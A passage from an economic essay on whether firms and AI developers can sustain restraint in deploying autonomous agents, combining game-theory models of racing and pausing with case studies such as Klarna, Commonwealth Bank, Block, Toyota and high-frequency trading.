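Nobody has this control over an open-weight model, which users can run without the developer's knowledge. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so restraint by the leading developers may only delay wider access to a dangerous capability. Suppose three developers each deploy an agent with an independent 2% risk of disaster, and four months later 100 other firms each deploy an open model with the same risk. The chance of at least one disaster rises from 5.9% to 87.5%,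 and it would still be 86.7% if the first three developers then withdrew their agents.

That calculation assumes a small firm's agents are as dangerous as a leading developer's, which may be wrong. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, and most firms can't match the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres. If a disaster requires a huge number of agents working together, only a few actors may be able to cause it, even when the models are freely available. But if one agent on a rented server could cause it, the concentration of computing power offers little protection.

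The protection may also weaken over time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 37 in three years. The largest chip owners would still be ahead because they could use the better algorithms on more chips, but many more actors could train models at a given level of danger. This suggests that agreements among a few developers are more useful for dangers that appear only at the frontier than for those that remain serious once the technology is common.

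Some of the actors will want to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI in cyber operations. Assurances, shared standards and published records can't make such attackers behave like careful firms. In Varian's model of attack and defence, the outcome depends on which side finds effort less of a burden relative to what it has at stake. If the defender does, it makes just enough effort to keep the attacker away, and the attacker gives up. If the attacker does, it keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can. Against such actors, a firm's restraint with its own agents helps less than a good monitor or a quick repair that everyone can use.

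## When rivals can keep each other restrained

Alder and Birch compete every year, so each can watch what the other does and respond, which a firm facing an unknown attacker cannot do. If Alder expects Birch to dismiss its clerks soon after Alder dismisses its own, defecting brings a short gain followed by a lasting loss. Two firms may then stay restrained even in a prisoner's dilemma, without a regulator or any concern for the public.

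### Retaliation in repeated play

Suppose the firms play the deployment game every year, and a disaster wipes out only that year's profits. Each firm follows what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, keeping its clerks until it notices that the other has deployed agents, and then deploying agents itself permanently.

Let T be a lone deployer's payoff for a year, R each firm's payoff from joint restraint, and P each firm's payoff from joint deployment. Let δ be the discount factor, which is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. If Birch notices a defection after L years, Alder gets T for L years and P in every later year. This is no better than getting R every year if

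δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what Alder gains each year by cheating, and the denominator is what it loses each year once Birch retaliates. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, T is 0.533, R is 0.5 and P is 0.32, so the ratio is 0.156. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint holds even if cheating goes unnoticed for 17 years. If firms value next year's profits only half as much as this year's, restraint still holds if cheating goes unnoticed for two years.

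*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) uses the same condition, with retaliation after one round, in an experiment that pairs people with AI players. Cooperation is possible there because the discount factor, a 0.8 chance of another round, exceeds the ratio of 0.35. But the paper also notes that mutual defection is an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma, so repetition doesn't ensure that firms choose restraint.

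The condition is much stricter when firms can ignore most of the danger. If a deployment has only a 2% chance of ruining the firms' profits rather than 20%, the ratio rises to 0.89. At a discount factor of 0.9, a rival would then have to notice cheating within a year.

### A lead that retaliation cannot undo

The formula is too favourable to restraint because it assumes that retaliation restores parity. In the formula, the firms share the market equally again once Birch also deploys agents, and Alder keeps no advantage from the years when only it had deployed them.

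Suppose instead that Alder keeps its two-thirds share after Birch responds. Its payoff under retaliation rises from 0.32 to 0.427, the ratio doubles to 0.31, and the longest tolerable delay falls from 17 years to 11. If Alder's share has grown to 78% of the market and Birch can't reduce it, Alder gets 0.5 even while Birch retaliates. Joint restraint would give it no more than that, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. To hold that share, Alder would have to be 3.6 times as strong as Birch at m = 1 but only 1.29 times as strong at m = 5, so Birch may have very little time to respond in a decisive contest.

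The rival must also be willing to retaliate. In the earlier example of chicken, Birch does better by holding back once Alder has deployed, so Alder has reason to doubt that Birch would retaliate. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han ran with human players, retaliation within a single round was not a punishment, because both players earned more when both were unsafe.

### Stopping for good

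The two models that Fudenberg and Koh published in 2026 let a firm build a lasting lead. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops developing its technology can't start again, though it keeps earning from what it has already built. The danger comes only from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

Let α be the proportional rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own technology advances, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's technology advances. Suppose Birch has stopped and Alder is deciding whether to advance by a small amount x. Advancing raises all Alder's future profits by a proportion αx but carries a chance hx of losing them all, where h is the hazard at that level of technology. The gain and the expected loss are both proportional to future profits, so the size of those profits doesn't affect the decision. Alder should continue while α is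 above h and stop when the two are equal.

If the firms decided together, they would both advance, and each firm's profit would grow only at the rate α − β. They would therefore stop earlier, when the hazard reached α − β.

One of the paper's examples shows how far apart these points can be. A firm's earnings from a given share of the market grow at a rate of 0.3 with its technology, and each unit of lead multiplies its odds of winning business by about 2.7. When the firms are level, this makes α equal to 0.8 and β equal to 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The formulas then give:

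| | Hazard when firms stop | Technology reached | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms decide together | 0.3 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Firms decide separately | 0.8 | 3.5 | 78% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond the higher point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and, as the only firm still racing, will prefer to stop too. Some equilibria may end the race earlier, but in this example none ends it before the technology reaches 1.9, by which time the chance of disaster is 44%. Firms that observe each other perfectly therefore avoid an endless race, but competition still pushes them well past the point they would choose together.

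### Slow news and distrust

If a firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the firm loses business while the rival continues, and the rival's progress may still cause a disaster. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard is constant at 1 per period, so two racing firms survive for one period on average. Measured in multiples of current profit, joint stopping is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping is worth only 0.74 if the rival never finds out.

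A firm benefits from stopping first if news of its stop takes less than 15 periods, on average, to reach its rival. With a delay near 15 periods, the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before a disaster, but that is enough because joint stopping is so much better for the firm than racing. Every equilibrium below this threshold ends the race eventually, though each firm would rather stop second and may hold out for a while. If the news is slower, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops. When news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

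These results change if each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop, whatever it sees. Firms willing to stop can still end the race in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed time, or one can stop first and hope the other will follow once it hears of this.

Faster news makes it safer to stop first. But it also tempts a firm to break an agreement to stop together, because the firm can keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. The cost of waiting for proof falls as the proof arrives sooner. When each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being willing to stop, the paper's example has these outcomes:

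| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What can happen |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 periods | Willing firms may stop together or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 periods | Every equilibrium races to disaster |
| Less than 0.56 periods | Stopping first can pay, and willing firms may end the race |

More transparency can therefore hurt before it helps. In this example, that happens only when each firm gives its rival roughly a 7 to 12% chance of being willing to stop. Faster news doesn't create a gap in which all stopping fails if firms trust each other more than that, and even instant news isn't enough for stopping to work if they trust each other much less.

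A more serious limitation is the assumption that danger ends when development stops. Agents that firms have already deployed keep acting, so they may remain dangerous after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger persists, a firm weighs its gain from advancing against how fast the danger grows rather than how large it is, because it faces the existing danger either way. In the example with α = 0.8, the danger never grows fast enough to offset the gain, so the firms never stop. Raising the danger by a fixed amount throughout makes this problem worse, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have little left to protect.

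### Pausing while safety catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can pause and resume development, with safety research continuing during pauses. The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that current safety work can handle, advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard may rise as the firm gets further past the threshold.

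Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which the firms advance together at the same speed as the threshold. They summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard. If the hazard stayed constant at this level, an endless race starting from the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

Racing rather than pacing adds 1 − g of capability in each period. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm's rival is going to race anyway, racing makes the firm's own profit grow faster by (1 − g)α. Suppose, for illustration, that g = 0.5, α = 0.6 and β = 0.5 over a year. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 30% a year, and they divide the possible outcomes into three regions:

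- When the effective hazard is below 5%, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not. Each firm does better by racing even if its rival races too.
- Between 5% and 30%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer to pace together, but neither wants to pace while the other races.
- Above 30%, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing is not. A leader would gain by pausing for a while even against a rival that never paused.

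An example from the paper shows why firms can get stuck in the middle region. Relative to their current profit, two level firms each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets slightly less than 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. So a leader's decision to slow down depends on whether it expects its rival to stop racing after catching up.

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or pauses while the follower races to catch up, and then both pace. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for lasting safety. If the firms have already gone too far above the threshold, waiting is no longer worthwhile and they keep racing, so restraint is easier to establish early.

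Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the illustration, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 6%. Greater patience also favours pacing, as does greater danger, provided the danger threatens the firms' own profits.

The firms in this model don't need to be very patient, because each sees the other's progress at once. With no delay, L in the repeated-game condition is zero and δ^L is 1, so restraint holds whenever the firms prefer joint restraint to joint deployment. Fudenberg and Koh find the corresponding result for pacing. When the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, the threat of an endless race can keep both firms pacing if and only if they value pacing at least as much as racing.

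### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger or become visible to the other firm. A firm that secretly races through a lag of L gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and the rival can't close the gap by racing at the same speed.

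With the values of the illustration above and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last:

| Annual hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing never lasts |
| 6% | 3 months |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 20% | 4.5 years |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

Firms can tolerate a longer lag in seeing each other's work when the race is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, follow firms' internal research. This would also make it easier to check conditional promises to slow down, like those some AI developers have made.

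### Different beliefs, unequal rivals and larger groups

In both models, restraint depends on whether the firms face the danger themselves, get timely news, can respond, and are confident that the rival will show restraint too. Real rivals may meet these conditions to very different degrees.

Firms that can ignore nine tenths of a 10% annual hazard act as if it were 1%. In the illustration, this moves them from the middle region to the one where racing is the only outcome that lasts. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, firms race even when a catastrophe would ruin them too. The paper differs from Fudenberg and Koh on what a firm's restraint can achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a leader that pauses can remove the danger for a time and may lead its rival to pause too. A pause has neither effect if the rival is certain to deploy anyway.

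Firms may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Alder believes the hazard is 10% a year and Birch believes it is 3%. Birch will race even if Alder is right and offers to pace, because Birch would gain more from racing than from any joint restraint if the hazard were 3%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such disagreements are likely even among developers who try to act responsibly, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome. Alder and Birch would need shared evidence about the risk, since better monitoring of each other's progress wouldn't help them here.

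The effect of inequality is harder to predict, because a leader has more time to respond to cheating but gives up more by waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where a catastrophe can be worse for a state than losing to the other. A state's best response is to pause once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. But in some conditions, most common when the states are nearly level, the only stable outcome is a race.

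*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also finds that near-equality makes restraint harder. The paper models two countries that pause AI development and monitor each other for secret work. A pause can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its progress comes from the leader's discoveries and there is less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret project could catch up. After two years it would need only 5.7 months. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, when the time needed to catch up falls below 6.9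 months.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These results are illustrative, and the model leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn. The results still suggest that a long pause needs either limits on new chips or monitoring that improves as chips accumulate. Gan examines a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause for five years.

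Larger groups don't necessarily weaken retaliation. If the prisoner's dilemma has ten firms, with s and the deployer's strength unchanged, the ratio in the repeated-game condition rises only from 0.16 to 0.34. A lone deployer has more to gain, but retaliation by nine rivals is much more dangerous.

The bigger problem is that one mistake or one reckless firm can lead the others to race. If each firm has a 2% chance each year of wrongly appearing to have cheated, a grim trigger starts a needless race in 4% of years with two firms and 18% with ten. More rivals can also delay when firms stop. In the *Racing to Ruin* example, five firms level with each other would stop at a hazard of 1.1 instead of 0.8, and the chance of disaster by then would be 89% instead of 78%.

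### Sharing the prize

Firms can also make restraint easier by agreeing that the winner will take less. Suppose the two firms in the *Racing to Ruin* example divide half of the market equally, regardless of who leads. A firm's own progress then raises its share only half as fast, so it stops when the hazard reaches 0.55 instead of 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 78% to 58%. If they divide the whole market equally, they stop where they would have if they had decided jointly, and the chance falls to 22%.

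A windfall clause, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes, weakens the contest in a similar way. Bova and colleagues find that firms in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman often have a selfish reason to sign one. Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5, so each considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster, and the maximum capability is 2. By the paper's formulas, each would agree to give away the entire prize if it considered the donation less than 42% as bad as a disaster. With five firms the limit is 67%, so they would sign even if they liked the good causes somewhat less than a rival's victory, because the race without a clause is so dangerous.

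Firms can still have this incentive after they learn who is ahead. In the earlier example, the leader has an advantage of 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. Suppose it considers the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. A clause that gives away 53% of the prize would then let it choose complete safety without losing the race. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.79, and the lagging firm would also gain.

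A leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe has no such reason to sign. The result also covers only the period before someone wins the race, so it doesn't show that the winner would pay.

### Rules that weaken restraint

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a modest safety rule, introduced where voluntary restraint falls short, can reduce safety when it binds only one of the companies responsible for a product's safety. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which grows with the final product's safety.

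In a simple case, revenue equals the safety level and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. Final safety falls to 0.49. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls almost to zero.

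The formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 would reduce safety in this case, by up to a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule for the specialist alone reduces safety however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. But the result requires that the developer would have paid for safety without the rule, which may not be true if customers don't reward safety.

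Weak rules can also undermine restraint between competitors. Suppose a rule halves the danger of each deployment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that s rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Retaliation becomes less frightening and lone deployment more profitable, so the ratio rises from 0.16 to 0.51. Restraint can now survive a delay of at most six years in noticing a defection, down from 17. If restraint then collapses, the annual chance of disaster rises from zero to 19%, even though each agent is safer.

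Stronger safety rules for both companies can increase both safety and profits. In Laufer and colleagues' model, requiring the developer to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1 doubles final safety. If the companies split revenue equally, it also raises each one's profit from 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have liked to promise this much without a rule, but the specialist would have cut its spending once the developer had paid its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

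## Companies that held back or reversed automation

In models of restraint, firms usually know the autonomy premium. Real companies often discover it by automating, and some find that it is negative. Suppose Birch replaces its clerks with software and processes 15 files an hour to Alder's 12, but makes so many errors that clients value each file 25% less. Birch's hourly output is then worth about the same as 11 of Alder's files, so its 25% lead in speed has become a 6% disadvantage in value. If Birch brings back its clerks, it is correcting a mistake, and it has good reason to dismiss them again once the software improves.

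A company shows stable restraint only if it believes automation would be profitable but holds back anyway, and continues to do so while its rivals automate. News reports about companies that "went back to humans" rarely distinguish this restraint from other reversals. They also tend to count jobs, which are only a rough guide to how autonomous a company's software is, because a company can dismiss half its staff and still have a person approve every action, or keep everyone and let its software act alone.

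### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is probably the best-known case of reversal. It froze most hiring outside engineering in 2023. In early 2024 it introduced a chatbot for customer enquiries, which it said could replace more than 700 full-time agents, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that Klarna expected the chatbot to add about $40 million a year to its profits. The chatbot handled routine enquiries efficiently but did poorly on cases that needed judgement or empathy.

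In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. He said customers should always know that they could talk to a person. But Klarna began with a pilot of only two human agents, who worked remotely and logged in when needed, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the interview. Klarna hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app. It had also forecast that its workforce would shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year.

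Klarna had about 7,000 employees in 2022 and about 3,000 when Entrepreneur reported on its plans. Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. He says about 20% of employees leave each year and Klarna doesn't replace them. If it replaced nobody, it would fall below 2,000 in two years, so his forecast seems to assume some hiring. He expects people to remain in jobs that depend on relationships, such as dealing with large retailers.

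Klarna's reversal therefore suggests a negative premium for difficult customer enquiries and a positive one for much of its other work. Siemiatkowski's explanation is consistent with Klarna automating the difficult enquiries too if a better chatbot could handle them.

Klarna was also preparing to go public, so it had reasons to advertise both its savings from AI and its concern for customers. Its market value later fell from $15 billion to $7.4 billion, but a lender's share price depends on much more than its customer service. Estimating how many customers Klarna lost because of the poorer service would require comparing it with a similar lender that kept its human agents throughout.

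### Forty-five jobs at the Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone.

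Weeks later the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or still take redundancy.

Both accounts of the calls could be true if the bot answered 2,000 simple calls but customers made more than 2,000 new ones. The reason for the reversal is also uncertain. The bank said its assessment was wrong, while the union credited weeks of pressure from workers. If the union is right, the reversal is better evidence of its bargaining power than of the bot's quality.

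The 45 jobs were about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre jobs, and the bank kept automating. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without human help, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cited a Bloomberg report that hundreds of chat workers had lost their jobs at a Johannesburg contractor that served the bank, where an Australian union presumably had less power to protect them. The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams* reported that the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote that month that smaller teams would do some of its work and that "pretending otherwise does not protect workers".

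Not all of the bank's later job cuts can be attributed to AI. When it eliminated about 120 roles in April 2026, the union linked only six of them to automation, according to The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. The bank said its workforce had grown in the previous financial year.

CBA's rivals weren't holding back either. ANZ cut around 3,500 roles, including about 1,000 contractors, and NAB and Bendigo Bank announced redundancies linked to technology. The case therefore can't show what happens when one bank holds back and its rivals don't. A chatbot that resolves nine in ten conversations may also serve customers badly, since a customer who gives up can look much like one who got an answer.

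### Block goes the other way

In February 2026 Block, the American company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut its workforce from about 10,000 to 6,000, one of the largest cuts any company has attributed to AI. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools and smaller teams had changed how a company could work, and predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year. He denied that Block was in trouble or had hired too many people, according to Observer's *Jack Dorsey Recasts Block as an A.I.-First Company* (2026).

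AI seems to explain only part of the cut, judging by Block's own figures. The company had said that Goose, its internal AI agent, was on track to save 25% of employees' time in 2025. If employees could use all of that time for other work, 7,500 people could do the work of 10,000. Cutting the workforce to 6,000 without reducing output would require a saving of 40%. Dorsey may have expected the tools to improve, but Block had also grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019. Even after the cut, it had about 50% more employees than it did then.

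Block's business did not collapse. Gross profit had been growing at 24% a year before the announcement and grew at 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Adjusted operating income almost doubled, from $480 million to $923 million, as CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026) reported. The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the increase:

| Third quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier | Effect on adjusted operating income |
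|---|---|
| Higher gross profit | +$580 million |
| Higher losses on loans and payments | −$240 million |
| Lower other costs | +$100 million |
| Total | +$440 million |

Most of the improvement came from higher gross profit, which was already growing quickly before the cut. Block may have saved more than the $100 million, because its other costs would probably have risen if it had kept all its staff. At $100 million a quarter, the savings would take about five quarters to cover the $495 million in restructuring charges.

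These figures show little sign that Block took customers from more cautious rivals. Cash App had 59 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and 60 million in September 2026, so its profit grew mainly because it earned more from each user. Some of the increase came from lending, and losses on loans and payments rose by 66%. A lender can increase its profits for a while by taking more risk, whatever it does with its staff.

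In 2026, two other payment companies announced much smaller cuts than Block's: Visa said it would cut about 7% of its workforce, and Mastercard about 4%. Both run different businesses from Block's, and neither was limiting itself to tool AI on principle.

It is also too early to judge what Block lost. If a company has too few people to maintain its software or develop new products, customers may not notice for several years. Block's spending on product development fell by 11%, and it reportedly made a second round of layoffs in November 2026, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026). Dorsey had said in February that he preferred one large cut to repeated rounds.

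### Automating the work but keeping the staff

Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that could handle about 47% of customer enquiries. IBTimes UK reports that instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs, Ingka retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers. Its interior design business had revenue of €1.3 billion in 2024. That figure overstates the profit from retraining, because Ingka would have sold some of the furniture anyway and revenue doesn't subtract the advisers' wages.

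Ingka chose not to dismiss people, but it let the chatbot answer customers without a person's approval. If restraint means limiting a system's autonomy, Ingka was no more restrained than Klarna. Its choice still shows that a firm can adopt automation and keep people who might later notice the system's failures or take the work back. Alder would be doing the same if it let the software make small payments alone while its clerks advised clients on tax.

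According to IBTimes UK, IBM found that hiring fewer junior employees left it short of experienced staff several years later. It now plans to hire more young people and redesign their jobs around AI. If IBM had foreseen the shortage, its premium from replacing junior staff would have looked smaller. Firms that measure only the first year's savings are likely to overestimate the premium.

### Robots in car factories

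Carmakers faced a similar choice in the 1980s. General Motors (GM) spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment, including robots, partly to catch up with Japanese competitors. Toyota used robots too, but added them more selectively and relied on workers to find faults and improve the process. GM's share of the American market fell from about 45% to about 35% over the decade.

The two companies also ran a factory together, which makes the comparison more informative. GM had closed its plant in Fremont, California, in 1982. Two years later it reopened as a joint venture called NUMMI, with Toyota's managers and methods and many of the old plant's workers. Womack, Jones and Roos (1990), in *The Machine That Changed the World*, compared NUMMI with one of GM's older plants and one of Toyota's plants in Japan:

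| Plant, 1987 | Hours to assemble a car | Defects per 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham | 31 | 135 |
| NUMMI, Fremont | 19 | 45 |
| Toyota, Takaoka | 16 | 45 |

NUMMI came close to Toyota's results without the most advanced automation of its time. But Framingham was not one of GM's highly automated plants, so the table shows the value of Toyota's methods rather than any harm from robots. Across a wider set of factories, Womack and colleagues found that automation helped and accounted for about a third of the differences in productivity, but how a company organised its work mattered more.

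Toyota automated where it expected a gain, and its selective approach made it more competitive, so it was not giving up an advantage for the sake of safety or principle. GM's decline also had other causes, including the design of its cars and its relations with suppliers and workers.

Tesla repeated part of GM's experience. It had designed a highly automated production line for its Model 3 car, but by the end of March 2018 it was making only about 2,000 cars a week, against a target of 5,000. In April its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that "humans are underrated". Tesla removed a complicated conveyor system and built an extra assembly line in a large tent, where people did more of the work. It made more than 5,000 cars in the last week of June.

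The extra workers probably helped, but Tesla was also fixing problems in battery production and adding capacity, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of removing robots. Tesla later resumed automating more of its work and began developing humanoid robots. Like Klarna, it had cut back automation that worked badly and hadn't committed to keeping people if the machines improved.

### Trading at the speed of machines

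Stock trading is a better test of restraint under a positive premium, because the advantage of speed is real and measurable. When the price of a share changes in one place, traders race to buy or sell at the old price elsewhere before anyone can update it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) studied these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using message records from the London Stock Exchange. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only successful trades, these records include failed attempts, so the researchers could see who had lost each race.

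"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses.

Each race was worth only about half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount by which a price can change. Together, the races added roughly 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or about £50 for every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races were worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

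A tiny lead wins the whole prize in these races, so a trader who required human approval for each trade would win none of them. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, which is at least 20,000 times as long as a typical race. The trader could still make money in other ways, such as holding shares for years, but couldn't use tool AI to compete for this prize.

The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, partly by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre. During the delay, the exchange can update the prices of some waiting orders before fast traders can trade against them. IEX began trading in 2013 and became a full stock exchange in 2016. It still operates, but handles only a few percent of American share trading.

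Larger rivals continued to sell fast connections. NYSE American, a smaller exchange owned by the parent company of the New York Stock Exchange, introduced a similar delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later. Most of the market never adopted a delay, even though the London results suggest that ending the races would benefit investors.

IEX could survive because competition among exchanges is much less winner-take-all than competition among fast traders. Brokers can send some orders to IEX and others elsewhere, so IEX can serve customers who value the delay without winning the whole market. The delay also applies to every trader on the exchange, so no trader has to slow down alone. IEX's founders presented the delay as a way to make trading fairer, but it was also the product they were selling. Publicity from Michael Lewis's 2014 book *Flash Boys* helped IEX find customers. Its survival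 is evidence that restraint can support a small business when customers pay for it, but weaker evidence that a company can keep sacrificing profit on principle.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Studies of many firms can show whether those that automate grow at the expense of those that don't. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to buy robots, so a simple comparison of firms with and without robots would overstate the robots' effect. To reduce this bias, the study compared changes in adopters with changes in non-adopters, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand.

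Firms that adopted robots increased their output by 20 to 25% within four years. Labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, but they increased employment by about 10%. Firms that didn't adopt robots lost many jobs as work moved to those that did.

If the whole increase in output reflected a growing lead in strength, that lead would have grown by about 5% a year. This happens to match the illustrative value of d, the advantage gained each period, in the earlier model of a widening gap. But a firm's output also depends on how customers and rivals respond to its lower costs, and four years of growth can't show whether the lead would keep growing or level off.

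*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found a similar shift between firms in French manufacturing. It identified 598 firms that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 in a sample of 55,390. These were only 1% of the firms but accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. The adopters became more productive and hired more people, while their competitors shrank. Total employment fell where adoption was more common.

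These results support the argument that rivals' automation can hurt a firm that doesn't automate. They don't show how much a firm loses by choosing restraint, because many non-adopters may have been too small to afford robots or may have had work that robots couldn't do. Managers who foresaw growing demand may also have bought robots to meet it, in which case some of their firms' growth would have happened anyway. And factory robots repeat programmed movements, so the results provide little evidence of how much a firm gains by letting software make decisions.

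*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and colleagues, 2024) used employees' CVs and job advertisements to measure how much American firms invested in AI skills from 2010 to 2018. Firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more also had roughly 20% more growth in sales over the period. The growth came mainly from new products and was concentrated among firms that were already large.

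That pattern would tend to preserve or widen existing leads. However, it covers investment in all kinds of AI, including tools that only make predictions, and the data end before companies could deploy today's agents. A firm that used AI to design products while people approved every decision would count as an investor in AI, even though it practised restraint. The most important comparison for Alder is between firms that use the same AI with and without human approval, and it would require records of how each firm supervises its software.

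### Companies missing from the stories

Reports about individual companies are a poor way to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because firms that hold back and fail rarely explain why. A small bookkeeping firm that loses its clients to a cheaper competitor may close or be sold. Suppose 100 such firms keep their clerks, and 30 fail, 60 carry on much as before, and 10 prosper by advertising human service. If journalists write only about those 10, restraint appears to succeed every time, although three times as many firms failed as prospered. Early studies of market pioneers had the same problem because they left out many brands that had disappeared.

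News coverage can also make automation look worse than it is. A company that replaces staff with AI and then admits a mistake makes a better story than one whose software works as expected. Klarna's pilot with two people attracted international attention, while the company eliminated thousands of jobs over several years, many by not replacing people who left.

IBTimes UK cites a CNBC report that around half of companies that replaced employees with AI later reversed course at a cost and rehired workers. Even if accurate, the figure excludes companies that never replaced employees, and it doesn't show what share of the dismissed workers each company rehired. A company that dismissed 1,000 people and rehired ten could count the same as one that rehired everyone.

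A fairer study would begin by listing every firm in a market before any of them deployed agents. Researchers would record each firm's reasons for holding back and how closely it supervised its software, then follow all the firms for several years, including those that closed or changed owners. They would also have to ask the firms that held back whether they expected to lose money by doing so, in order to distinguish those sacrificing an advantage from those waiting for better software.

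## AI developers that paused or withheld systems

AI developers explain their decisions to hold back more often than banks or carmakers do. They have published policies stating when they would pause, and in October 2026 one described a delay in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. These documents make it easier to tell whether a developer expected to lose something by holding back. But developers usually held back a model or a training run, and only sometimes limited how far an AI system could act on its own.

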